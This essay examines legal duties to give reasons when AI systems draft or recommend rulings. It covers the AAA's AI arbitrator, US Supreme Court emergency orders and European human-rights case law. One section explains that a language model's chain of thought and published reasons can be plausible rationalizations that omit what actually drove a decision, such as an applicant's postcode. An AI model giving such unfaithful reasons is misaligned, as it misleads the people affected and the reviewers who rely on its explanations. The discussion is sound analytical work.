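# Legal duties to give public reasons, applied to AI judges and administrators

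## What a duty to give reasons is for, and how AI systems now take part in decisions

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to state the factual and legal grounds for a decision. It falls on adjudicators, which here means judges, tribunals, arbitrators, officials and anyone else who decides a case about another person's rights or duties. For example, a planning office usually has to give reasons when it refuses a building permit, as does a court when it orders a tenant to leave. AI systems can now write the reasons, propose the result, or do both, and the law has to establish what the duty requires when they do.

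Different adjudicators owe the duty under different laws. Danish and German administrative law each have a general rule that authorities must explain their decisions. British law has no such rule, but particular statutes impose the duty on most of the officials whose decisions people challenge in court. Judges in Europe owe it as part of the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to require them. Arbitrators, who are private persons the parties choose to decide their dispute, owe the duty under arbitration statutes and any rules the parties adopted. Under the United Nations model law on arbitration, which many countries have enacted, arbitrators must give reasons for their award unless the parties agree otherwise.

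Lawyers usually say the duty serves four purposes. First, it lets the losing party understand the decision and appeal. A parent who learns only that a claim for carer's compensation "does not meet the conditions" cannot tell whether to send a better medical certificate or give up. Second, it gives a reviewer something to check. If a licensing board says it refused a taxi licence because of a conviction, a court can find out whether the conviction exists and whether the statute makes it relevant. Third, it lets the public judge the institution. A newspaper can compare two hundred eviction rulings, for example, to see whether hardship counts equally in every district. Fourth, it makes the adjudicator think. A judge inclined to find for the plaintiff sometimes discovers, while writing the judgment, that the argument does not hold.

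AI drafting threatens some of these purposes more than others. A clear and legally sound text helps the losing party and the reviewing court to some extent, whoever wrote it. But the fourth purpose, the discipline of writing, affects only the person who has to write. An office that handed its drafting to an AI system could therefore publish better prose than before and lose that discipline altogether without anyone outside noticing.

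### Justification and causal explanation

In a hypothetical case, an applicant claims unemployment benefit 34 days after losing a job. The limit is 30 days, but the authority may accept a late claim for good cause. The applicant encloses proof of a short hospital stay. An AI system recommends refusal, and an official signs a letter explaining that the claim came four days late and that the hospital stay, early in the period, left ample time to file. The explanation is true, and the law allows refusal on that ground. But if someone reruns the file, changing only the postcode to one across the river, the system recommends acceptance.

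The late filing and the weak excuse are a *justification*, meaning grounds that support the decision, whether or not they produced it. "The postcode tipped it" is a *causal explanation*, an account of what produced the decision. Stated reasons are *faithful* when they report what produced the decision, and a *rationalization* when they are plausible but were composed for a decision that something else produced. The refusal letter is a rationalization, even though it contains no false statements and the official who signed it believed every word.

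The example depends on the authority's discretion, because hidden causes affect decisions where the law leaves room for judgment. If the statute had barred all late claims, the postcode could not have affected the decision of a system that applied it correctly.

Some lawyers doubt that the duty should cover the causes of a decision. No one expects a caseworker to describe the activity of their neurons, and a printout of a machine's arithmetic would be just as useless to the applicant, since neither connects the facts of the case to the statute. On this view, a sufficient justification protects people because it lets them test the decision against the law. The argument is sound for neurons and arithmetic but much weaker for the postcode, which is a cause that is easy to state and probably the applicant's best ground of appeal. An applicant who had only the letter would argue about the hospital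 stay and lose. Legislatures have also sometimes required more than justification. German law, for example, requires an authority to state the main reasons that moved it to decide, which means stating causes.

### How a language model produces a decision and the reasons for it

Most current legal drafting tools use a language model, which is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers set the function's internal numbers during training, first by having it predict enormous quantities of existing text and then by rewarding the outputs that human graders or automatic checks score highly. When an official enters a benefit file and asks for a ruling, a refusal means only that "refuse" came out more probable than "accept"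 at that point in the output. Anything in the file, including the postcode, can shift that probability.

Many current models produce *written reasoning*, also called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text typically goes over the facts, tries out rules and compares possible results. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has counted the days in writing is more likely to get the deadline right. But the model generates this reasoning word by word, like all its other text, and the result is not a log of the underlying computation. That computation consists of many layers of arithmetic that are not expressed in words. An applicant's postcode, for example, can push the model towards refusal at every step, and can even affect which considerations the written reasoning takes up, without appearing in it.

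The published opinion is a separate text, typically written after the result is fixed. Someone instructs the model to write a decision letter refusing the claim, at a given length and in the house style. The model generates prose that fits the result and resembles the opinions in its training data, which cite many statutes and dates but very rarely acknowledge that a claimant's postcode influenced the decision. The official may then edit the letter. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the letter reflects the model's written reasoning, which some providers show to users only in summary or not at all. Asking the system afterwards why it refused the claim does not solve this problem, because it produces its answer in the same way.

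So the decision, the written reasoning and the opinion can each differ from the other two. How often they differ is an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful.

### Degrees of involvement

Much depends on how far the adjudicator has handed the work over to an AI system. In the lightest use, the system finds precedents or condenses four hundred pages of exhibits into five. The human still decides the case and writes the ruling, but a fact left out of the summary may well be left out of the ruling too.

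When an AI system is used for drafting, a human decides the case and the system writes the opinion. The stated reasons can be faithful only if the adjudicator gives the system the actual grounds for the decision and makes sure that the draft keeps to them. If a judge types only "dismiss the claim and write reasons", the opinion will be a rationalization, because the system has to come up with grounds for a result the judge has already reached.

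When an AI system recommends, it proposes an outcome, usually with reasons, and a human accepts or rejects it. When it decides, the outcome takes effect without human review, as when a program refuses an application and sends the refusal letter.

These boundaries are not sharp. An official who has ninety recommendations to sign in one morning, and signs them all, has left the decisions to the system, whatever the formal procedure is. The term *AI adjudicator* therefore covers both systems that make the decision outright and systems whose recommendation or draft settles the case in practice. Some judiciaries, including Quebec's, now give their judges guidance on such tools.

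Arbitration has already brought the problem before the courts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first case to seek a court's view on whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. In Canada, an apparently novel decision set aside an arbitral award for over-reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award free of glaring errors such as invented citations. A good model can produce the same smooth, accurate text for an arbitrator who never opened the file as a careful arbitrator would write.

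### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, now runs a service in which AI drafts both a proposed result and the reasons for it. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Cases are decided on documents, without a hearing or live witnesses. Both sides must opt in; otherwise the case goes through the association's ordinary process. The National Law Review reported that the service accepted claims of up to $25,000 while it took only construction cases.

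The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, explained in its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that "AI arbitrator" is shorthand for "a series of agents", that is, programs that each handle part of the process. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the system uses retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software first fetches relevant passages from a defined collection and places them in the model's input. Retrieval makes invented authorities less likely, but it does not show which passages, if any, influenced the result.

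The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version effective from 18 February 2026, require the claimant to pay $2,500, which also covers the human arbitrator's fee. Each side then has ten business days per round to file its statements, evidence and legal authorities, and neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside those submissions. The AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

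The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the current page for the service, describes how the award comes about:

1. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. It generates an overview of the case with a timeline, the parties' positions and the key issues. The parties can comment on this for the human arbitrator's benefit.
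3. It prepares summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and edits.
4. It analyses those issues, and the human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. It drafts an award, which under the rules contains "brief reasoning" and may include damages and attorney's fees.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs and issues the award.

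In one respect this design is better than asking a model for a result and then for an opinion to match, because the analysis of the issues comes before the award and a person can correct it while that can still change the outcome. But the timetable is tight, with the award due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After issuing the award, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

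The American Arbitration Association is slightly inconsistent about who decides cases in its AI service. On its page for the service, it says that only the human arbitrator decides the case. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalizes. The AI therefore both recommends an outcome and drafts the decision. Whether it is also an AI adjudicator depends on how often human arbitrators depart from its draft, which readers cannot tell from a signed award. Bloomberg Government reports that the association's guidance for arbitrators who use AI requires them to exercise independent judgment and check outputs against trusted sources.

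The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. That same month the association launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding, simulated decision for planning or settlement. The association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns readers not to confuse the simulator with the arbitration service. Later in 2026 the association extended the AI arbitrator from construction to commercial disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone. The AI arbitrator handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. The association also planned to extend it to disputes between health insurers and care providers.

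The association advertises awards that come 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less. It says early results in construction cases show savings of about this size. But Quinn Emanuel gives the same figures while reporting that no award had yet appeared by March, so the figures probably began as estimates.

Ordinary software faults can also produce a result that does not follow from the reasons given for it. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list a repaired fault that let the step that determines the award use the analysis of the issues before that analysis was complete. An award could therefore have rested on a partial analysis while the reasons given for it looked complete. Another repaired fault had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before they had given the required feedback on the key issues. Four faults were still open, including one that sometimes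 prevented the analysis of the key issues from being generated and one that could make a summary page wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement.

The parties would have trouble finding out. They see the summaries of their own submissions and the final award, but never the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft. Under the rules, they also agree not to call the human arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any related lawsuit. A party may request copies of case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential.

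## Deciding which rulings need written reasons

The American Arbitration Association's rules require "brief reasoning" in its AI-drafted awards. The law does not require reasons for every ruling. Juries usually return verdicts without them, and judges deal with minor requests, such as more time to file a document, in a single line. A duty to give reasons for AI rulings therefore has to specify which rulings it covers. Much of the evidence on the effects of leaving important rulings unexplained comes from the US Supreme Court, which has decided major policy questions, at least temporarily, in emergency orders of a few sentences.

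### Emergency orders at the US Supreme Court

An emergency application typically follows a defeat in a lower court. A federal trial judge, for example, issues an injunction that stops the government from applying a new policy. The appeal may take years, so the government asks the Supreme Court for a *stay*, an order that suspends the injunction in the meantime. The application goes first to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who can refer it to the full Court. The justices then decide on short briefs, usually without oral argument. The applicant is supposed to show that it will probably win the appeal, that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and that the balance of interests favours granting it. The Court often grants the stay without explaining how the applicant met this test.

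The name "shadow docket" comes from Baude (2015), in *Foreword*, an article about the orders and summary decisions that the Court issues outside its normal procedure. Baude argued that many of them were less transparent than the Court's decisions in argued cases and that some deserved more explanation. Others prefer "interim docket" because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* explains, a stay in theory lasts only until the courts can consider the case in full.

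These orders have become far more common. *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026) counts 140 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in the term that ended in October 2025, and 133 in the next. The Court granted relief in 31 cases in the first of those terms and 21 in the second, compared with eight to ten a term about five years ago. Much of the increase comes from the federal government. *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026) reports that the second Trump administration had filed 41 applications by late September 2026, compared with 19 in four years under Biden and a total of eight in the sixteen years under Bush and Obama.

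The news organisation ProPublica used a narrower count that excludes death penalty cases and procedural requests. It found 63 emergency orders and 56 signed decisions in argued cases in the term that ended in October 2025. This was the first term in the two decades it examined in which emergency orders outnumbered signed decisions. Only 17% of the justices' votes on such orders left any public record. However, the Court's explanations of its emergency rulings have increased over time, according to a data analysis on SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court.

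In 2026 Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and prominent critic of these orders, noticed what seemed to be a "newfound commitment" by the Court to publish an opinion whenever it intervened, but the practice did not last the term. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 September contains a stay in *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, a case about deporting people to countries other than their own. The order suspends the trial court's judgment, lists questions for the parties to argue in December and names three justices who would have refused the stay, but it gives no reason for granting it. In June 2025 the Court had also stayed an earlier ruling in the same litigation without an opinion, and the government then deported eight men to South Sudan.

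### What lower courts made of thin orders

An unexplained order mainly affects the parties if no one else has to follow it, but in 2025 the Supreme Court made clear that other courts must follow its own unexplained orders.

In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. Federal statutes allowed such removals only for cause, and the Court had upheld a law of that kind in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In June, a trial judge in Maryland nevertheless ruled for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom the president had also dismissed. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling in July in *Trump v. Boyle*, holding that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It added that its interim orders do not settle the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion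 in like cases."

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, found little to follow in *Wilcox*, counting one sentence hinting at the likely outcome of the case and two on the balance of harms. She wrote that the majority was "layering nothing on nothing" and that next time it would have two under-reasoned orders to cite. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted for the stay, acknowledged that when the Court may overrule a precedent but grants only a stay, it may leave lower courts with "extended uncertainty and confusion", so he would have taken up the whole case at once. On the podcast Divided Argument, Baude noted the irony that the sentence about "like cases" was the most the Court had ever said about why its interim orders bind anyone.

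The dispute became sharper in August. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, had cancelled grants it connected with diversity programmes, gender identity or COVID-19. The trial judge, William Young, found the cancellations arbitrary in a 103-page opinion. His complaint was itself about missing reasons. Stohr reports in *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* that the agency had never defined the research it was excluding and had relied on circular reasoning in templated letters.

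But in April the Supreme Court had issued a short interim order in *Department of Education v. California*, another dispute about cancelled grants. It said the government would probably succeed in showing that such claims for payment belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court. Young thought the new case "somewhat different", because the plaintiffs were challenging a policy as well as demanding money. All three appeals judges agreed that the case could stay where it was. They tried to reconcile *California* with older precedents, and noted that these researchers, unlike the earlier plaintiffs, could not keep their projects running without the grants.

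In the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), five justices sent the claims over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims, citing *California*, an earlier emergency order. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that lower court judges are "never free to defy" the Supreme Court, and said this was the third time in weeks that it had had to step in. Part of this criticism is fair, since Young, the trial judge, had cited the dissents in *California* as persuasive authority. But the justices disagreed about how far *California* reached. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others thought the new case was different and would have left all of it with Young. Four justices would have suspended Young's judgment in full. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote to send the grant claims to the Court of Federal Claims and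 leave the challenge to the policy with Young, a split neither side had proposed. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the Court had now decided what would happen to hundreds of millions of dollars based on "a half paragraph of reasoning" in *California*.

If nine justices read their own order so differently, a trial judge's misreading is weak evidence of defiance. When a ruling gives no grounds, the next adjudicator cannot tell which facts mattered. On PBS's *Kagan criticizes fellow justices over lack of explanation*, the legal journalist Amy Howe gave the example of an application in which the government offered three grounds for relief. The Court granted it without saying which ground had persuaded it, so a judge with a later case that shared only one of them would have to guess. Some judges decline to guess, including the trial judge Tanya Chutkan, who refused to extend an emergency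 ruling on deportations to another case and wrote, "This court cannot make that leap" (The Washington Times, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) also reported that ten of twelve judges who spoke to NBC called the lack of explanation a problem.

The same difficulty would arise inside a benefits agency. Suppose an AI system handling appeals accepts the claim filed 34 days after a job loss and gives no reasons. A local office cannot tell whether the system excused the delay because of the hospital stay, treated four days as too few to matter, or misread the date. The problem gets worse if the office also uses an AI system that learns from past outcomes, because that system may learn to rely on any feature the successful claims happen to share, including the postcode.

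### The case for leaving reasons out

Defenders of short orders first cite urgency, since a stay cannot prevent harm that has already happened, however well the Court explains its decision. A Justice Department spokesperson told Walker that without timely relief "any administration's priorities could be tied up in litigation for years."

They also say that drafting an opinion five justices can sign takes time, because all nine may agree on a result for different reasons. The Supreme Court advocate Kannon Shanmugam made this point in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*, though he conceded that more reasoning would be better, other things being equal.

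Kavanaugh warned in 2024 that a written opinion at an early stage of a case can have a "lock-in effect". He was writing separately in *Labrador v. Poe*, a dispute over an Idaho law on medical treatment for transgender minors. At that stage the justices have seen little evidence and heard no argument, but lower courts will treat their preliminary view as the answer, and the justices may find it hard to abandon later. Barrett has described the same risk, saying in an interview quoted by SCOTUSblog, "We might be writing sooner than we want to be."

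*Trump v. Boyle* badly weakened this last argument. If lower courts had been free to ignore interim orders, leaving out the reasons would have kept the legal question open. Once they had to follow those orders in like cases, the outcome was locked in anyway, and the missing reasons left them with less guidance on which cases were alike. A court that wants to avoid lock-in can state its grounds briefly and say that they are provisional.

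A hasty opinion can also contain mistakes, but readers can find them. In September 2025, when the Supreme Court let immigration agents resume stops that a trial judge had restricted, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that people lawfully in the country would be "free to go after the brief encounter". ProPublica could compare this claim, which a bare order would not have contained, with its own finding that agents had detained more than 170 citizens, some even after learning they were citizens.

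The Court does not accept these excuses from others either. According to a SCOTUSblog commentary, if a trial judge granted an injunction without saying why, a higher court would probably at least send the case back for an explanation.

### One-line affirmances

Courts also leave out reasons in routine cases. Under Rule 36 of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country, a panel may affirm a decision without an opinion if it finds no error and an opinion would have no value as precedent. The judgment then consists of little more than the word "affirmed" and a reference to the rule.

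A one-line affirmance is easier to defend than an unexplained stay. The losing party normally has the reasons of the trial court or the patent office, whose decision still stands, and later courts do not have to treat the affirmance as precedent. An unexplained stay suspends a decision that usually came with reasons and gives none of its own. But a one-line affirmance can leave it unclear which grounds the appeal court accepted. In *TecSec v. IBM* (2013), a trial court had given two independent grounds for its decision, and the Federal Circuit had affirmed in one line. When the dispute came back, the Federal Circuit held that its affirmance had not settled one of those grounds for either party, because nobody could tell whether the panel had relied on it.

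The practice suggests a limited exception for AI adjudicators. A reviewing body can reasonably affirm in one line if the first decision gives full reasons that somebody has checked. If an AI system wrote those reasons and nobody checked them, a one-line affirmance may leave the losing party without a human-tested explanation at either stage.

### What changes when an AI system drafts

AI drafting weakens urgency as an excuse for not giving written reasons, because a language model can produce a 2,000-word opinion in minutes. The human check may still be too slow. In a real emergency, such as an order to remove a child from a violent home, the authority can issue the order at once and send checked reasons within a few days. But the system should record its grounds before the order goes out. Otherwise the later opinion may well be a rationalization of a result already in force.

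An AI system that decides alone does not have to agree on reasons with anyone. A panel of humans that uses one still does, but a polished draft makes agreement easy. Three tribunal members who would once have argued over the grounds may all sign a text that none of them would have written. Those arguments delayed the opinion, but they sometimes exposed bad reasoning.

Earlier rulings can still lock in the wording of later ones, and AI systems add a new way for this to happen. If a drafting tool retrieves earlier rulings to use as templates, it can copy a careless sentence from one urgent case into hundreds of later rulings, even though no law makes that sentence binding. An authority can reduce this risk by labelling provisional rulings and excluding them from the tool's searches.

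The workload argument changes most, because the work shifts from writing reasons to reading them. If an authority issues 100,000 rulings a year, each with 2,000 words of reasons, it produces 200 million words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 13,300 hours, or a little over eight full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year each.

In eight minutes, a reviewer can read an opinion and notice that it contradicts itself, but can't open the file, find the medical certificate and check that it gives the date the opinion relies on. If a proper check takes two hours per ruling, the authority needs 200,000 hours, or 125 full-time staff. An authority that says a human has "reviewed" each of its rulings should therefore have to say how long the review took.

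### Comparing three rules

A legislature could require reasons in every case, only when someone asks, or in every case with a check on a sample. The table assumes that one person in ten asks for reasons, that the authority checks all the reasons it gives on request, and that the sample is 5%.

| Rule | Rulings sent out with reasons | Rulings checked | Hours of checking a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons always, all checked | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
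| Reasons on request | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Reasons always, 5% sample checked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Requiring reasons for every ruling, without requiring anyone to check them, is the cheapest rule to formally comply with and probably the worst in practice. The authority can send out 100,000 fluent letters that nobody has compared with the files. Checking every letter solves this, but may cost at least as much as the AI system saved.

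Giving reasons only on request made sense when writing them was most of the work. With an AI system, the rule mostly saves the work of checking them, and it has two serious defects. People who ask are more likely to have a lawyer, or at least to know they can ask, so errors against everyone else go unnoticed. And if the system writes the reasons only after a request, perhaps weeks later and after a software update, it is explaining a decision that a different version may have made. To avoid this, the authority would have to store the reasons at the time of the ruling, and it would then have little excuse for withholding them from the person concerned.

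If an authority writes reasons for every ruling and checks a random sample, everyone has reasons they can challenge and the authority can measure their quality. Suppose it makes 100,000 rulings, and the reasons in 2% of them contain a serious error. A sample of 5,000 would include about 100 of these faulty rulings, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. About 1,900 others would go unchecked, so when checkers find an error whose cause could affect other rulings, such as a misread form, the authority should search all its rulings for that error and correct it.

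Random sampling is poor at catching rare faults. If a fault affects 50 rulings in a year, a 5% sample misses all of them about 8% of the time. If it affects ten, the sample misses them all about 60% of the time. The ten people affected might all speak the same minority language or share an unusual medical condition. Reviewers therefore also need to check rulings selected by type of case and in response to complaints.

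The best general rule is to require written reasons for every ruling and check a sample of them, with a full check where a mistake would do most damage. The full check should cover rulings that take away someone's liberty, home or main income. After the events of 2025, it should also cover any ruling that other adjudicators will have to follow, even a provisional one, because one bad explanation can spread through thousands of cases. A bare order is enough for a short extension of time or an unopposed claim granted in full. Most of the more than 27,000 emergency applications that ProPublica identified over two decades were procedural requests or requests to stay an execution. Few people would miss a written opinion on a filing deadline, but a prisoner who is refused a stay of execution has the strongest claim of all to know why.

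## Setting the standard of adequate reasons in European law

Most of the European rules on how much a ruling's written reasons must contain come from two courts. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights to the courts of 46 countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg applies EU law to the EU's own institutions and to national authorities that carry out EU rules. Both courts developed their tests for decisions that people wrote, and both look mainly at the text of the decision.

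### Which arguments a court must answer

The starting point is *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. A Dutch dairy farmer wanted to produce more milk without paying a penalty levy, which he could do only if he had invested at least 100,000 guilders in extra stands for his cows. The tribunal multiplied his 330 square metres of new stands by 240 guilders per square metre, a price he had given in writing, and got 79,200 guilders. At the hearing he gave a new price of 342.85 guilders, which would have brought the total to about 113,000, but the tribunal refused to consider it because it came too late.

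The farmer complained in Strasbourg that the tribunal had not dealt properly with several of his arguments. The Court held that Article 6 obliges courts to give reasons but does not require "a detailed answer to every argument". It added that it would not examine whether a national court had answered the arguments adequately. The farmer lost on this point but won on another, because the Dutch government had the power to set the tribunal's judgments aside.

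Later that year the Court set a limit in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented a bar in Madrid since 1960. His landlord sued to evict him for installing another company's gaming machines, which the landlord regarded as unauthorised subletting. One of Ruiz Torija's defences was that the landlord had sued too late. Spanish law allowed fifteen years for such a claim, and the bar had contained jukeboxes, billiard tables and similar machines for much longer. The trial court ruled for him on the subletting and did not consider the time limit. The appeal court disagreed about the subletting and ordered the eviction without addressing the time limit.

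By eight votes to one, the Strasbourg judges found a violation. Ruiz Torija had clearly argued that the landlord was too late and had offered evidence for it, and the appeal court would have had to dismiss the claim if he was right. That was enough for the Strasbourg judges, who did not decide whether the landlord was too late. They also refused to treat the appeal court's silence as an implied rejection, since a time limit is a different legal question from subletting. Readers of the appeal court's judgment could not tell whether it had rejected the argument or forgotten it.

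On the same day, the Court decided *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994), about a trade mark for clocks. The Japanese company Orient Watch asked a Spanish court to cancel Rita Hiro Balani's mark because its own trade name, registered in Japan in 1951, was older. She answered that she also owned a mark from 1934, "Creacions Orient". Spain's Supreme Court cancelled her later mark without mentioning the 1934 one. The Spanish government called her argument hopeless because the 1934 mark covered imitation articles and not watches, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument a year earlier in another case between the same parties. The Strasbourg judges again found a violation by eight votes to one, so answering the argument in an earlier case did not excuse the Supreme Court from answering it in this one.

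Together, these cases require a court to answer an argument expressly if the party stated it clearly, it would change the result if correct, and the rest of the judgment does not already imply the answer. When a court uses an AI system, even a perfect answer in the system's internal files would not help the court meet this duty if the ruling leaves it out.

Judge Rudolf Bernhardt, the lone dissenter at the European Court of Human Rights in both Spanish cases, asked who decides whether an argument is important. He thought Spain's own Constitutional Court, which had read the eviction judgment as implicitly rejecting the argument that the claim came too late, knew Spanish law better than an international court did. His objection has some force in the trade mark case, because the European Court had to take a view of Spanish law to know whether a mark for imitation articles could ever defeat a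 name for watches. It is weaker in the eviction case, because a claim that comes too late fails whatever its other merits.

A drafting tool can apply the rule before it writes anything by listing the arguments and checking, for each one, whether the result would still stand if that argument were correct. Someone should then read the arguments the tool marked as harmless, because any decisive point it missed would be among them.

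Ruiz Torija, the tenant, won in Strasbourg but received none of the almost 30 million pesetas he claimed for his losses, because the Court would not speculate about what the appeal judges would have decided had they considered the time limit. It awarded him one million pesetas for legal costs.

### Adopting someone else's reasons

An appeal court may adopt a lower court's reasons rather than write all of its own. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a nurse with a law degree sued a man for three million pesetas in fees for advice the nurse said he had given on buying land at auction. The trial judge found that the nurse had not proved he did the work. The appeal court adopted the trial judge's findings and reasons, and added that nothing in the file showed the nurse had acted as counsel in the related foreclosure proceedings. The nurse had never claimed to have done so, because his case was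 about advice given outside those proceedings.

The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, found a violation by 22 votes to eight. The Court's Grand Chamber of seventeen judges unanimously disagreed. The trial judgment had dealt with the nurse's actual claim at length, and the appeal court could in principle simply endorse it. The appeal judgment was therefore adequate even though the reasons it added partly missed the point. The judges conceded only that fuller reasons "might have been desirable".

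But the Court had attached a condition to this freedom in *Helle v. Finland* (1997). A court that gives sparse reasons, or borrows them from the court below, must in fact have addressed the essential issues and not merely endorsed the earlier findings. This condition concerns what the judges did, not only what they published. By analogy, a judge who signs a draft written by an AI system may adopt its words but must have considered the decisive issues personally. Whether the judge did so is hard to prove, as it is with arbitrators who draft with AI.

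### Jury verdicts

Juries in several European countries convict without giving reasons, and the Strasbourg Court accepts this as long as the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the proceedings. Two Belgian cases show when this condition is met and when it is not.

*Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) concerned Richard Taxquet, whom a jury had convicted of taking part in the murder of a government minister. The jury answered 32 yes-or-no questions about eight defendants, and only four of the questions concerned him. Those four used the same words for every defendant and mentioned no specific fact about his part in the crime. Taxquet could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jury or how the jury had distinguished him from the others. The Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation.

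In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), a mother had killed her five children, and the only real dispute was whether she was responsible for her actions. The court's psychiatrists had concluded at the end of the trial that she could not control them. The jury nevertheless found her responsible, without giving reasons. The Grand Chamber found no violation, by ten votes to seven. It relied on the questions put to the jury, on the long public debate about her mental state, and on the separate sentencing decision, which mentioned her determination and cold-bloodedness. The narrow vote is understandable, because someone convicted against the psychiatrists' opinion might reasonably want to know why the jury rejected it, even though the proceedings made clear what the jury had decided.

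An AI adjudicator that only answered a list of questions, without giving reasons, would fit awkwardly into this exception. The Court accepts juries that give no reasons because many countries have long entrusted verdicts to lay people who deliberate in secret, and there is no such tradition for computer programs. *Taxquet* is still a useful warning about standard-form reasons. An authority that sends eight tenants the same paragraphs, with only the names changed, explains its decisions to them about as poorly as the jury questions explained Taxquet's conviction to him.

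### Arbitrary reasoning and newer cases

The Court generally leaves mistakes to national courts of appeal but makes an exception for extreme ones. In *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (No. 2)* (2017), a woman had already won one case in Strasbourg because a Portuguese court had convicted her on appeal without hearing her in person. She then asked Portugal's Supreme Court to reopen the conviction. It refused, reading the Strasbourg judgment as finding a procedural flaw that cast no serious doubt on the conviction.

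The Grand Chamber explained that a court's decision is arbitrary, in breach of Article 6, only when it gives no reasons or bases them on a manifest error of fact or law that results in a denial of justice. It decided by nine votes to eight that there was no such error in the case before it. The judges split almost evenly over whether a court had plainly misread one of their own court's judgments, so the exception will not cover many ordinary errors. A judgment that depended on a nonexistent statute would be much more likely to qualify.

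Newer judgments apply the older rules to particular kinds of request. When a party asks a court of last resort to refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, that court must give reasons if it refuses. The Court of Justice's case law recognises three grounds for refusal: the question is irrelevant, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is obvious. ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts in the EU, reports that the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation in *Gondert v. Germany* on 16 December 2025. *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, a note by the Human Rights Court's registry, now cites *Gondert* among the leading judgments on the subject. The Human Rights Court rejected a related complaint by a Mr De Simone as manifestly ill-founded.

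The European Court of Human Rights decides simpler cases in short judgments. In *Vorobyova*, it unanimously found a breach because the national courts had not answered the applicant's arguments, and it listed their failings in a table at the end of the judgment.

None of these disputes concerned AI drafting, but courts bound by Article 6 have started to use AI tools. In 2024 a judge at the district court of Gelderland, in the Netherlands, used ChatGPT to help estimate the working life of some solar panels and said so in the judgment. The estimate affected how much compensation one neighbour owed another. The Strasbourg case law has no general rule that a judge must disclose such help. Under that case law, the losing neighbour would have a stronger complaint if he had filed an expert report with a different figure and the judge had ignored it.

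### What EU law requires of authorities

For authorities, the duty is written into the treaties. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they rest. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's obligation to give reasons in a wider right to good administration. Fink and Gentile (2023) point out in *Article 41* that the Charter provision binds only EU bodies, but that a general principle of EU law imposes a parallel duty on national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law. A national office therefore owes reasons under EU law when it refuses a visa under EU rules, but may owe them only under national law when it refuses a fishing permit.

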